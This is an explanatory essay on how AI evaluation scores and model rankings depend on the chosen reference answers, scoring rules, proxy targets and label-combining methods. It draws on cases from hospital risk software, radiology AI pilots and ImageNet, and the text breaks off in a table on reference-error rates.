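# How a model's measured quality depends on the chosen reference answers

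## What it means to score a model against reference answers

Most evaluations of AI models put a set of questions to a model, compare its answers with reference answers chosen beforehand, and report how well the two agree, usually as a percentage. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them. Machine learning researchers call the reference answers the *ground truth*, but people produce them, and people make mistakes and disagree. A score therefore reflects both the model and the reference answers. How much it reflects each is partly a matter of arithmetic and partly a philosophical question.

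### The parts of an evaluation

Each question in a test is an *item*, and the answer that counts as correct for it is its *reference answer*. All the reference answers together form the *answer key*. A *scoring rule* compares the model's answer with the reference answer and returns a mark, and the score is normally the average of the marks. *BayesAME* (2026), which deals with estimating a model's score from a fraction of the questions, sets this out in the usual notation: a benchmark (a published test for comparing many models) is a list of pairs, each an input with its ground-truth response, and performance is the mean item score over all the pairs. Written so that every ingredient shows, that is

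$$S(\text{model};\ \text{items},\ \text{key},\ \text{rule}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{rule}(a_i, k_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $a_i$ is the model's answer to item $i$ and $k_i$ is the reference answer. The items, the key and the rule make up the *standard*. A headline such as "the model scored 83%" leaves out everything after the semicolon.

A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the reference answers. *BayesAME* allows two rules. The first gives 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. The second gives the probability that the model assigned to the reference answer. If a model assigns a probability of 0.51 to the correct option and chooses it, it scores 1 under the first rule and 0.51 under the second, even though the item and reference answer are the same.

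Scoring rules for open questions can be much more detailed. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of models that do research on the web, gives marks of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. When the reference answer is a range of values, a model must give a range that covers at least 80% of it and state how it derived that range to get a full mark. Coverage between 30% and 80% gets half a mark. A single figure counts as a range of width zero, so a model that gives the exact midpoint and shows its working gets 0 under the default rule. There may be good reasons for this, perhaps to encourage models to state their uncertainty, but readers can't infer the rule from the final percentage.

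Scoring does not always end in a plain average, and the same output marked against the same reference answers can get more than one score. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) gives the example of a program that looks for targets in images. It finds 30 targets, misses 18, and flags 12 things that are not targets. Its *recall*, the share of the targets that it found, is 30 out of 48, or about 0.62. Its *precision*, the share of its detections that were targets, is 30 out of 42, or about 0.71.

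*Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes the item score, the benchmark score (the average over items) and the mean over several benchmarks. It ranks models by that last mean, which gives each benchmark equal weight. One question in a benchmark of 100 therefore counts as much as a hundred questions in a benchmark of 10,000.

The formula treats the model's answers as fixed in order to isolate the effect of the reference answers. This is a simplification, because models can answer differently from one run to the next. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) warns that when papers underreport their code, tuning and variation between runs, others may be unable to reproduce even how the methods rank.

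### Two keys, two winners

Suppose a test has five items, each with options A and B, and gives one point for each answer that matches the key. Models X and Y each take the test once. Two evaluators then mark both answer sheets, each using a different key.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Points with key 1 | Points with key 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | A | B | A | B | A | | |
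| Key 2 | A | B | A | A | B | | |
| Model X | A | B | A | B | A | 5 | 3 |
| Model Y | A | B | B | A | B | 2 | 4 |

X wins by 5 to 2 with key 1, but Y wins by 4 to 3 with key 2. Neither model changed, and the same answers were marked both times. X's score drops from 100% to 60% and Y's rises from 40% to 80%, so a reader who saw only these percentages might well conclude that X had got worse and Y had improved a great deal.

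X and Y gave the same answers to items 1 and 2, so they score the same on those items under any key. They differ on items 3, 4 and 5, and because each item has only two options, exactly one of them matches the key on each. X therefore wins under any key that agrees with it on at least two of those three items. Five two-option items allow 32 possible keys, and X wins under 16 of them and Y under the other 16. If every key were equally good, there would be no basis for ranking one model above the other, so an evaluator who ranks them needs a justification for using one key rather than another.

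Jaton, who spent two years observing an image-processing laboratory, describes an example from *saliency detection*, the task of picking out the object in a photograph that first draws the eye. In 2007 Liu and colleagues produced the first ground truth for this task on natural photographs, with reference answers based on rectangles that people had drawn around the object. A year later Wang and Li pointed out that their own program, which roughly followed the object's outline, would score lower against the rectangle than a less accurate rival. They made a second set of reference answers for 300 of the photographs, based on the objects' contours. The rival's output in their illustration was imaginary, so they showed that changing the reference answers could reverse a ranking, but not that it had done so for two existing programs.

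### Where the term "ground truth" comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries and archives for the origin of "ground truth". The Oxford English Dictionary's oldest example is from an 1833 poem, where it means a fundamental truth. The technical use comes from remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. CIA documents from early 1964 use the term for actual conditions at places under aerial surveillance, and the dictionary's first example of this sense is from a conference paper published in 1965. Woodhouse found no conclusive first use, but he thinks the term most likely came from military reconnaissance. Its meaning was close to literal, since one person interpreted the picture taken from above and another went to the place and looked.

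Some people in remote sensing soon had doubts about the term "ground truth". *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971) reported that it had "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection errors had sometimes made the ground truth false, and suggested "surface observations" instead. The term stayed in use. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978), written for NASA, described collecting it for a "supervised approach" to classifying land cover by computer from satellite data. In a supervised approach, people supply examples labeled with the correct class, and the computer uses them to classify the rest. Much of machine learning works this way, so the term could plausibly have entered machine learning through land-cover mapping.

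When the term "ground truth" moved into machine learning, it lost its tie to direct observation. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) contrasts its meaning in geography, where it is what direct observation provides, with its meaning in machine learning, where it is the set of outcomes, "obtained by any means", that people use to build a model and compare with its output. *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) describes it as "what is assumed to be true by the system".

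In the five-item example, the two keys give opposite answers to items 4 and 5, so at most one of them can be ground truth in the sense of observed fact. Both are ground truth in the looser sense of what an evaluator assumes for the purpose of the test. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, write of "a ground truth" as one of many that people could have constructed for the same task. Evaluators of AI models also use the term in the looser sense, to mean the set of answers they treat as correct, whether or not those answers are correct. But people still read the results with the older sense, observed fact, in mind. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) observes that people usually treat reference data as perfect, though the data rarely are.

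Even direct observation can give a misleading reference value, as one of Woodhouse's examples shows. Weather stations on the Greenland ice measure how much sunlight the surface reflects, and researchers check satellite readings against them. A station measures at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covers about 214,000. A study he cites found that the stations overestimated reflectance across the pixel by up to 10%. Researchers had often blamed the satellite for the mismatch, but the station readings were accurate only for the smaller area they covered. Woodhouse would keep the term "ground truth" only for plain categories, such as whether a field holds wheat or barley. In remote sensing, he argues, it is just a colloquial name for what the international standard on measurement accuracy calls the "accepted reference value", and he suggests "best available measurement" as a possible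 replacement.

For the systems behind current chatbots and image generators, reference answers matter most at the testing stage. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Jaton explains that most generative AI relies on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels and output targets are used only for evaluation. He adds that most finished products combine this method with supervised components, so human labels also influence the models themselves.

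### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this. The weakest is that a model's score depends on the standard. A stronger one is that the ranking of models depends on the standard, so a new key or rule can put a different model on top. The strongest is that there is no fact about which model is better apart from a standard, meaning the items, the key and the rule.

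The dependence of scores on reference answers is the easiest to find in practice, although real cases seldom isolate it. Högberg and colleagues describe investigators who trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The investigators then trained a new classifier to assign the same pixels to 5 coarser classes and got 92%. Because the model and the reference answers both changed, the 18-point gain cannot be attributed to the reference answers alone. Still, a gain is unsurprising. If each coarse class simply merges several fine ones, merging the old classifier's outputs in the same way could not have lowered its accuracy, because every correct pixel would stay correct and some confusions would disappear.

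A change in scores need not disturb the order. Go back to key 1 and reverse its first two entries, so that it reads B A A B A. X falls from 5 points to 3 and Y from 2 to 0, and X leads by three points as before, because the two models had given the same answers to the altered items. A new rule can have the same harmless effect. If every wrong answer costs a point, X still has 5 with the original key 1 and Y has −1, which is a different pair of scores in the same order. (The reverse cannot happen: no two models change places unless the score of at least one of them changes.)

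Researchers who build cheaper benchmarks rely on this gap between rankings and scores. *EvalBuilder* (2026) has a language model construct a small test to replace an expensive one and lets it edit both the tasks and the scoring logic. The main aim is to preserve the expensive test's ranking of the models, with agreement between the scores as an additional check. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* likewise uses the Spearman rank correlation, which depends only on positions in a ranking. A ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but deciding whether a model is right often enough to be used at all also requires its score, and therefore a reliable answer key.

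The two-key example shows that the order of the models depends on the standard, but it does not show that no model is better independently of a standard. Suppose the items are aerial photographs of five fields, A stands for wheat and B for barley, and someone who walked the fields wrote down key 1. A clerk then copied the list but swapped the last two entries, which produced key 2. Y scores higher than X with key 2 only because of this copying error. The order still depends on the key, but X is better at telling wheat from barley in these five fields, and would be even if nobody had written a key.

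Suppose two models, X and Y, must pick the more polite of two replies to a customer, and two groups of people with equal claim to judge each write an answer key. X scores higher against one key and Y against the other, and no independent check can settle which key is right. The claim that a model's quality depends entirely on the chosen key has some force here. But one could still hold that X is better by the first group's standards and Y by the second group's, and that both of these are facts about the models.

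Wang and Li plainly thought their case was more like the wheat. They treated the reversal as a reason to replace the rectangles, which makes sense only if a contour is a better answer to where the object is. Qiu similarly separates benchmark progress, meaning a better score on a fixed dataset and protocol, from progress on the imaging problem the dataset was meant to represent. Inferring the second from the first requires an argument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares benchmarks to intelligence tests, with models as the test takers and data instances as the test items, and argues that any inference from scores to performance on unseen data needs supporting assumptions. Even if the answer key is perfect, X's score of five out of five measures only its performance on those five fields.

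An evaluator's choice of task can change which model wins, but it does not determine the correct answers. In the wheat example, a defender of the strongest claim could reply that somebody chose to test telling wheat from barley, and that Y might have won if they had cared about spotting irrigation instead. That is true, but once the task is fixed, the evaluator has no say in what grows in the fourth field. The strongest claim holds only if, even after people agree on what they are asking, nothing outside the key could show the key to be wrong.

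## How the desired outcome becomes an answer key

How people make an answer key partly determines whether outside evidence could show it to be wrong. They begin with a *target*, the outcome or quality they want the evaluation to capture. To turn the target into a key, they choose what to record, which categories to allow, whose answers to use, how to combine conflicting answers, and which items to drop. Each choice can change the scores, and some can change which model ranks first.

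### Choosing the target

Evaluators often have no record of the target, so they use a *proxy*, something they can record more easily. In a well-studied example, American hospitals use commercial prediction software to find patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using its risk scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year and did not use race as an input.

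The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. It was a much worse guide to health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The health system spends about $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so software that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

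The trouble came from using cost to stand for need, so an auditor who checked every cost against the bills could have found nothing to correct. Comparing the product with its rivals would not have helped either. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used products, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on two-thirds of the data, changing only the outcome each predicted. One outcome was *avoidable costs*, which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. In the remaining third, they calculated what share of all costs and illness was accounted for by the 3% of patients each predictor rated as highest risk.

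| Predictor trained on | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three columns of shares work like three answer keys. The predictors and patients stay the same across columns, so any change in the order of the predictors comes from the choice of outcome. With total costs as the outcome, the cost predictor comes first and the chronic-condition predictor last. With chronic conditions as the outcome, the order is reversed. The ranking therefore depends on the key, which is unsurprising because each predictor does best on the outcome it was trained for. The gaps in performance are small, at most 4.4 percentage points. The selected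 patients differ much more, and the share who are Black nearly doubles from the cost predictor to the chronic-condition predictor.

The abstract reports a larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but these figures come from a simulation, not a new label. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

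The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. A hospital records a condition only once somebody has diagnosed it, so patients who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. However, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, showed the same pattern as the diagnoses. The program's real target is how much each patient would benefit from extra care, which even a perfect measure of illness would not capture. Health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and the study adopts that assumption without testing it.

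Still, a better proxy greatly reduced the disparity. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and left the rest of the process unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

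### Diagnosis as a proxy for disease

In medical imaging, the target is usually the patient's condition, and the proxy is often what a radiologist concluded from the image. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing a radiology department at a large American hospital while its managers, themselves radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. Developers reported the accuracy of most of these tools as an *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the brain tumor tool, the developers reported a similar score suited to outlines.

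The managers then ran pilot studies, with reference answers of their own.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' reference answers | Hospital's reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outline by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outline by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
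| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some, one radiologist for most |

None of the five tools met the managers' expectations. One manager called the tumor outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumor. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives a milder account, in which only "several" of the tools did extremely poorly. The hospital still went ahead with three. It wanted the chest tool only to move urgent cases up the queue, with radiologists still reading every image,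 and the managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumors was so bad that almost anything would be better.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing two parts of an expert's knowledge. *Know-what* is the explicit part, such as the word "malignant" in a report. *Know-how* is the practice that leads a radiologist to that diagnosis: comparing the image with earlier ones, weighing the patient's history, ordering another scan, asking a colleague. An answer key contains only know-what. The managers learned, for instance, that readers in the mammogram study had worked without earlier images so that they and the tool would have the same information, although skipping those images normally counts as malpractice.

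The distinction is useful, but it does not explain everything that went wrong. A patient with cancer needs a tool that finds it, and may not care whether the tool works the way a radiologist does. Know-how matters for an answer key in two narrower ways. If experts label images without the information they usually have, their reference answers will be worse than their ordinary judgments. If no later test can settle the question, as with bone age, the quality of the expert's method is the main evidence that the answer is right.

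The pilots are also weaker evidence against the tools than they seem. They used both new patients and new reference answers, so a poor result could mean that a tool failed on the new patients or that it disagreed with the new radiologists. For the two breast cancer tools, the hospital's answers were probably less reliable than the developers', because the hospital relied on one radiologist's opinion for most cases, while the developers had biopsies for many or all of theirs. The managers recognized this problem, and one said that both the mammogram tool and the radiologist were often wrong.

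### Drawing the categories

After evaluators choose what to record, they must decide which answers the key can contain. The two separately trained classifiers of Martian terrain mentioned earlier scored 74% with 14 classes and 92% with 5. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the difference. A random guess is right 7% of the time with 14 classes and 20% with 5. If the scores are rescaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect classifier gets 100, they become 72 and 90, still 18 points apart.

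The higher score may not make the classifier more useful to the people who want to land a rover. If one of the five classes combined firm ground with sand that could trap the wheels, the classifier could identify the class correctly every time and still not help the rover avoid the sand. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which set of classes is right without knowing what the mission planners need to distinguish. That seems correct, though which kinds of ground would stop the rover is still a factual question for the planners to answer.

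Categories can also hide what people did not know. A popular 1981 mushroom dataset takes its labels from a field guide that had three relevant groups: edible, poisonous and of unknown edibility. The dataset's creator combined the unknown mushrooms with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were. A model must therefore call these mushrooms poisonous to be marked correct, although nobody had established that they were and some may be harmless. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many published results would change if the third group were restored, and it is impossible to find out from the dataset alone because the labels are merged.

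Whether it was a mistake to merge unknown mushrooms with poisonous ones depends on which question the label is meant to answer. If the question is "should I eat this?", the merger is sensible, because eating a poisonous mushroom is much worse than throwing away an edible one. If the question is "is this toxic?", the answer key labels some mushrooms poisonous without evidence from the field guide. A reader who sees only the word "poisonous" will probably assume the second question.

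The hospital's chest X-ray pilot involved a similar decision. The managers changed the label of one condition, an enlarged heart, from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases would move up the queue. They based the change on which findings they considered urgent enough to matter, not on new information about anyone's heart.

### Instruments, experts, crowds and simulations

The next decision is where the labels come from. Högberg and colleagues compare four sources: direct measurement, expert interpretation, agreement in a crowd, and synthetic data. Someone has to decide what the output counts as even with direct measurement, which looks the least dependent on opinion. For example, researchers cataloging fresh impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if they had one picture of the place without it and a later one with it. A crater that formed last year in a spot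 no spacecraft had photographed before would be missing from their catalog. A model that recognized the crater as fresh from its appearance would then be marked wrong if the catalog were the answer key.

Experts can label things that no instrument measures directly, but they are expensive and their labels vary. In a project on brain scans, neurologists spent hours painting regions of the images by hand. Radiologists disagree about the same scan, and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10% to 20% of cases, and a separate finding that initial mammograms miss up to 12% of breast cancers in the United States. Researchers could learn the second figure only by checking the radiologists against something else, such as later diagnoses. No such check exists for bone age, so that kind of error rate can't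 be calculated.

Crowds are a cheaper way to label very large collections. Roughly 49,000 people in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them. Each worker looked at images and answered whether a given thing was present. This question is easier than "what is in this picture?", but the answers are less informative. A worker may correctly confirm that a photograph contains a dog even if the main subject is the ball next to it. Crowds suit tasks that need only everyday knowledge, and even then the workers may understand a word differently from the people who wrote the instructions.

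Synthetic data can give the most certain reference answers because the evaluator makes each item and so knows what is in it. For example, researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans and tested how well people and models detect them. The researchers know exactly where each artificial nodule is, but they are less sure whether the nodules look enough like real ones for the results to apply to patients.

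Two sources can give very different scores for what seems to be the same task. In a single-author preprint, Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, studied models that assign subject labels to scientific documents. Such systems usually learn from *operational* labels, the ones that an archive's indexers and software produced in the course of their work, and developers often test them on more labels from the same process. For fine-grained subjects, the models' Micro-F1 was about 0.54 on operational labels and about 0.03 on independently verified ones. (*Micro-F1* pools the decisions on all labels and takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.)

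Vasquez plausibly attributes this huge drop to the key, since a model that has learned an archive's habits will do well when the key follows the same habits. But his framework varies both the training labels and the test labels, so the drop may not come from the key alone. The models also still ranked the right subjects above the wrong ones to some extent, which a model that had learned nothing about the documents would not do. The score of 0.03 may therefore partly reflect a poor rule for deciding how many of the top subjects to assign, or two sets of labelers who drew the lines between fine subjects differently.

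Evaluators sometimes keep using a source they distrust because they have no other. Högberg and colleagues cite Jaton's account of a benchmark for personalized cancer immunotherapy. Some people contested the benchmark's accuracy, but it remained in use because it was the only one that worked.

### Combining several labels into one

When several *raters*, the people who supply the labels, label the same item, the evaluator has to combine their answers into one reference answer. The radiologists in the hospital study averaged their estimates for bone age and reached a consensus for chest X-rays. For categories, the usual method is a majority vote. If three of five raters call a field wheat and two call it barley, the key lists the field as wheat, usually with no record of the disagreement.

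Majority voting works well when raters are mostly right and make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are two options and each of three raters is right 80% of the time. The majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are, which has a probability of

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

A majority vote filters out mistakes that only a few raters make, but it makes mistakes that most raters share more likely to enter the answer key. If three raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, a small improvement. On a misleading item, where each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater.

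A majority vote also gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. Dawid and Skene addressed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They worked on patient records, where several clinicians may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method estimates both the true answers and each rater's reliability from the labels alone. For each rater $j$, it uses a table of error rates $\pi^{(j)}_{kl}$, the probability that the rater answers $l$ when the truth is $k$. It also uses $p_k$, the share of items whose true category is $k$. The procedure has four steps.

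1. Make a first guess at the true answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat that guess as correct. Count how often each rater gives each answer for each true category, which yields the error rates, and how common each category is.
3. Use those estimates to calculate, for every item $i$, the probability $q_{ik}$ that its true category is $k$, given the answers $l_{ij}$ that the raters gave:

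$$q_{ik} = \frac{p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k\,l_{ij}}}{\sum_m p_m \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{m\,l_{ij}}}$$

4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the first guess, so that an item with a 70% chance of being wheat counts as 0.7 of a wheat field and 0.3 of a barley field. Stop when the numbers settle, and record the most probable category as the reference answer.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Carol label 100 aerial photographs as wheat or barley. They all agree on 70. Ann disagrees with the other two on 3, Ben on 13 and Carol on 14. For simplicity, assume that the two crops are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on one as on the other.

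Measured against the majority, Ann is right 97% of the time, Ben 87% and Carol 86%. In 3 photographs, Ann says wheat and the others say barley. For each of these, the probability that Ann is right and the other two are wrong is 0.97 × 0.13 × 0.14, or about 0.018. The probability that she is wrong and they are right is 0.03 × 0.87 × 0.86, or about 0.022. Ann therefore has about a 44% chance of being right, so barley is still more likely, but by much less than the two-to-one vote suggests. The method then counts those photographs as partly correct for Ann, which raises her estimated accuracy and lowers the others'. In the next round, her chance of being right is 54%. Once the estimates stop changing, her estimated accuracy is 99%, against 84% for Ben and 83% for Carol. Her chance of being right where she disagrees with both is then 86%, so the method labels all 3 photographs wheat, against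 the majority.

Those 3 reference answers can determine which of two models ranks higher. Suppose the models give the same answers for the other 97 photographs, but on these 3 the first model matches Ann's labels and the second matches Ben and Carol's. Two evaluators could start from the same labels by the same three people and still rank the models differently. The second model leads by three points if the evaluator uses the majority's key, while the first leads by three points if the evaluator uses Dawid and Skene's.

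The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true category is fixed. Which key is better depends on this assumption, and the labels cannot fully test it. If Ben and Carol had learned to identify crops from the same faulty guide, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement could raise the method's estimate of their accuracy. Using the method also requires a reason to believe that the raters are mostly right, because the labels in this example fit equally well with the theory that all three are usually wrong and that every field they agree to call wheat is really barley. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from that theory, but only visiting some fields would rule it out. If competent raters disagree because the question has no single answer, a more sophisticated way of choosing one does not help.

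### Leaving items out

Evaluators may also drop items, often because raters disagreed about them. ImageNet's creators, for example, kept an image only if enough workers agreed on its label. Dropping disputed images makes the remaining reference answers more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier, because images that people find hard to label are often hard for models too.

Dropping disputed items can reverse the ranking of two models if they have difficulty with different items. Suppose raters agree on 80 items out of 100, and a reliable check later settles the other 20. Model X answers 76 of the agreed items and 4 of the disputed ones correctly, while model Y answers 72 and 14. Y scores higher on the full test, 86% to 80%. If the evaluator had dropped the disputed items, X would have scored higher, 95% to 90%.

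The best-known experiment of this kind is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They repeated the original process as closely as they could, and for ImageNet they tried to match how often crowd workers had confirmed that an image fitted its label. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set and by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set, but the models ranked in almost the same order as on the old sets.

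The gaps between models grew on the new test sets. A one-point difference in accuracy between two models on the original test became about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for years, and might have chosen models that happened to suit those images. If that were why the leading models were ahead, their lead should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the models failed to generalize to them.

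A small change in how the images were chosen moved the scores by more than many published improvements, but it barely affected the ranking. That is reassuring for anyone who uses such a test to pick the better of two models. But the ImageNet experiment kept the same target, categories and type of labeler, so it doesn't contradict the hospital result, where the predictors swapped ranks when the target changed.

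How people prepare the test items can also affect a model's score. Högberg and colleagues describe publicly available MRI data that someone had processed in undocumented ways, which made the task easier than it would be with raw scans. A model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected data. Even if the reference answers were good, the score would have misled a hospital that wanted to use the model.

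### Is every answer key a construction?

Jaton concludes from the saliency-detection project he observed that a computing problem can itself be a product of research, and a provisional one, though people usually think of it as the starting point. The scientists had to work out together what the program should receive and return. The result was a ground truth, which they could use both to shape the program and to evaluate it.

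He suggests two ways of looking at an algorithm, which he regards as complementary. In the *axiomatic* view, it is a set of instructions for solving a given problem as well as possible. In the *problem-oriented* view, it is a set of instructions for retrieving outputs that people defined while formulating the problem. In the earlier saliency example, we take the axiomatic view when we ask which program finds objects better, and the problem-oriented view when we consider that someone first had to decide whether "finding" an object means putting a box around it or tracing its edge.

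Högberg and colleagues go further and claim that every ground truth is constructed, meaning that it results from decisions about which sources to trust, how to interpret observations and what to write down. They prefer the phrase "constructing sense" from data because "making sense" suggests that the right labels already exist and only need identifying.

One is that the datasets are the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that different steps would have led to a different ground truth. This is true of all the cases above, and it shows that people chose how to make each key. As the wheat and barley example made clear, it does not show that the answers are up to them. The reply also does not rule out that something can be both constructed and correct, which is a question for later.

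Another objection is that experts can work as *oracles*, who are always right, or as *sensors*, who neutrally record what is there. The reply to this objection is stronger. Medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements. If a radiologist gives two incompatible answers about one scan, either at least one answer is wrong or the question is too vague to have an answer. This refutes the idea of an infallible expert, but it is hard to reconcile with the broader claim, since a radiologist can only be wrong about a tumor if there is a fact about the tumor.

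A third objection is that more data, or more kinds of data, could solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues answer that better data might improve models but cannot remove the element of choice. The health-care case supports them on the amount of data. The manufacturer had data on almost 3.7 million patients, but the bias remained because every patient had the same kind of label. The case for more kinds of data is stronger than they allow. The researchers discovered the bias by comparing costs with diagnoses and laboratory results, and they reduced it by including health in the label. Someone still had to choose the new label, but they had evidence for preferring it.

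The last objection is that documenting all these choices takes work, and so does building several ground truths for one problem and testing models on each, which Högberg and colleagues also recommend. They reply that the work is necessary if people want ground truths to be reliable, but they do not estimate how much is needed. The amount probably varies a lot. The hospital already had records of both spending and illness, so scoring the same predictors on each needed no new labels. A second set of brain outlines would require neurologists to spend many more hours painting scans, and an evaluator with a limited budget might reasonably prefer to have them check a sample of the existing outlines.

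## What wrong reference answers do to scores and rankings

Evaluators can estimate what share of the reference answers is wrong by having experts check a random sample. That share limits how much the errors can change a model's score and how large a true lead they can reverse, whatever their cause. Estimating these effects more precisely requires knowing whether the model tends to make the same mistakes that appear in the reference answers.

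### How far a score can move

A *reference error* is a reference answer that is wrong by the test's own stated question, such as "barley" for a field of wheat. Take a test in which every item has one right answer and a model gets one point for matching the key. Let $e$ be the share of items that are miskeyed, meaning that they have a reference error. On these items, let $t$ be the share that the model really gets right, and $u$ the share on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. On all the other items, matching the key and being right are the same thing, so let $c$ be the model's accuracy there. Then

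$$\text{true accuracy} = (1-e)c + et, \qquad \text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)c + eu,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + e(u - t).$$

No answer can be right and also match a wrong key, so $t$ and $u$ add up to at most 1, and $u - t$ lies between −1 and 1. A score therefore differs from true accuracy by at most $e$. If 3% of the key is wrong and a model scores 88%, its true accuracy on the full test is between 85% and 91%.

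A small change in the score can hide many changed marks, because $t$ and $u$ have opposite effects on it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports how one image classifier's marks changed when researchers corrected the labels of a test built from images that models often fail. The classifier gained marks on 26% of the images it had originally got wrong and lost marks on 13% of those it had originally got right, because in those it had named things that were not in the picture. For a model that started at 60%, those rates would mean 10.4 points gained and 7.8 lost. Its score would rise by only 2.6 points, although its marks would have changed on 18% of the images.

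For two models X and Y, the gap changes by

$$e\,[(u_X - t_X) - (u_Y - t_Y)],$$

which is at most $2e$ in either direction. A true lead of more than $2e$ is therefore safe, and so is a measured lead of more than $2e$, which is the one an evaluator can see. Smaller leads can reverse. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, X is really right on 900 items and Y on 850. If X is right on all 30 miskeyed items while Y gives the key's wrong answer on all of them, X scores 870 and Y scores 880.

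As in the five-item example, only the items on which the models differ can affect the accuracy gap. If X and Y differ on 100 of the 1,000 items, experts can settle which model is more accurate on the test by checking only those 100 reference answers.

The limit of $2e$ is useful only when errors are rare. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the reference answers are wrong in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries. At that error rate, $2e$ is 74 points, which is larger than almost any lead between competing systems.

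### When the key's errors are independent of the model's

The worst case needs an unlucky pattern of errors. A milder assumption is that a model with true accuracy $A$ is just as accurate on the miskeyed items as on the rest, so that $t = A$. If every item has two options, a model that gets a miskeyed item wrong must have chosen the key's answer, so $u = 1 - A$. The identity then becomes

$$\text{measured accuracy} = A(1-e) + (1-A)e = e + (1-2e)A.$$

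A model gets points when it and the key are both right or both wrong. For two models, this gives the following scores.

| Share of the key that is wrong | Score of a 95% accurate model | Score of a 90% accurate model | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
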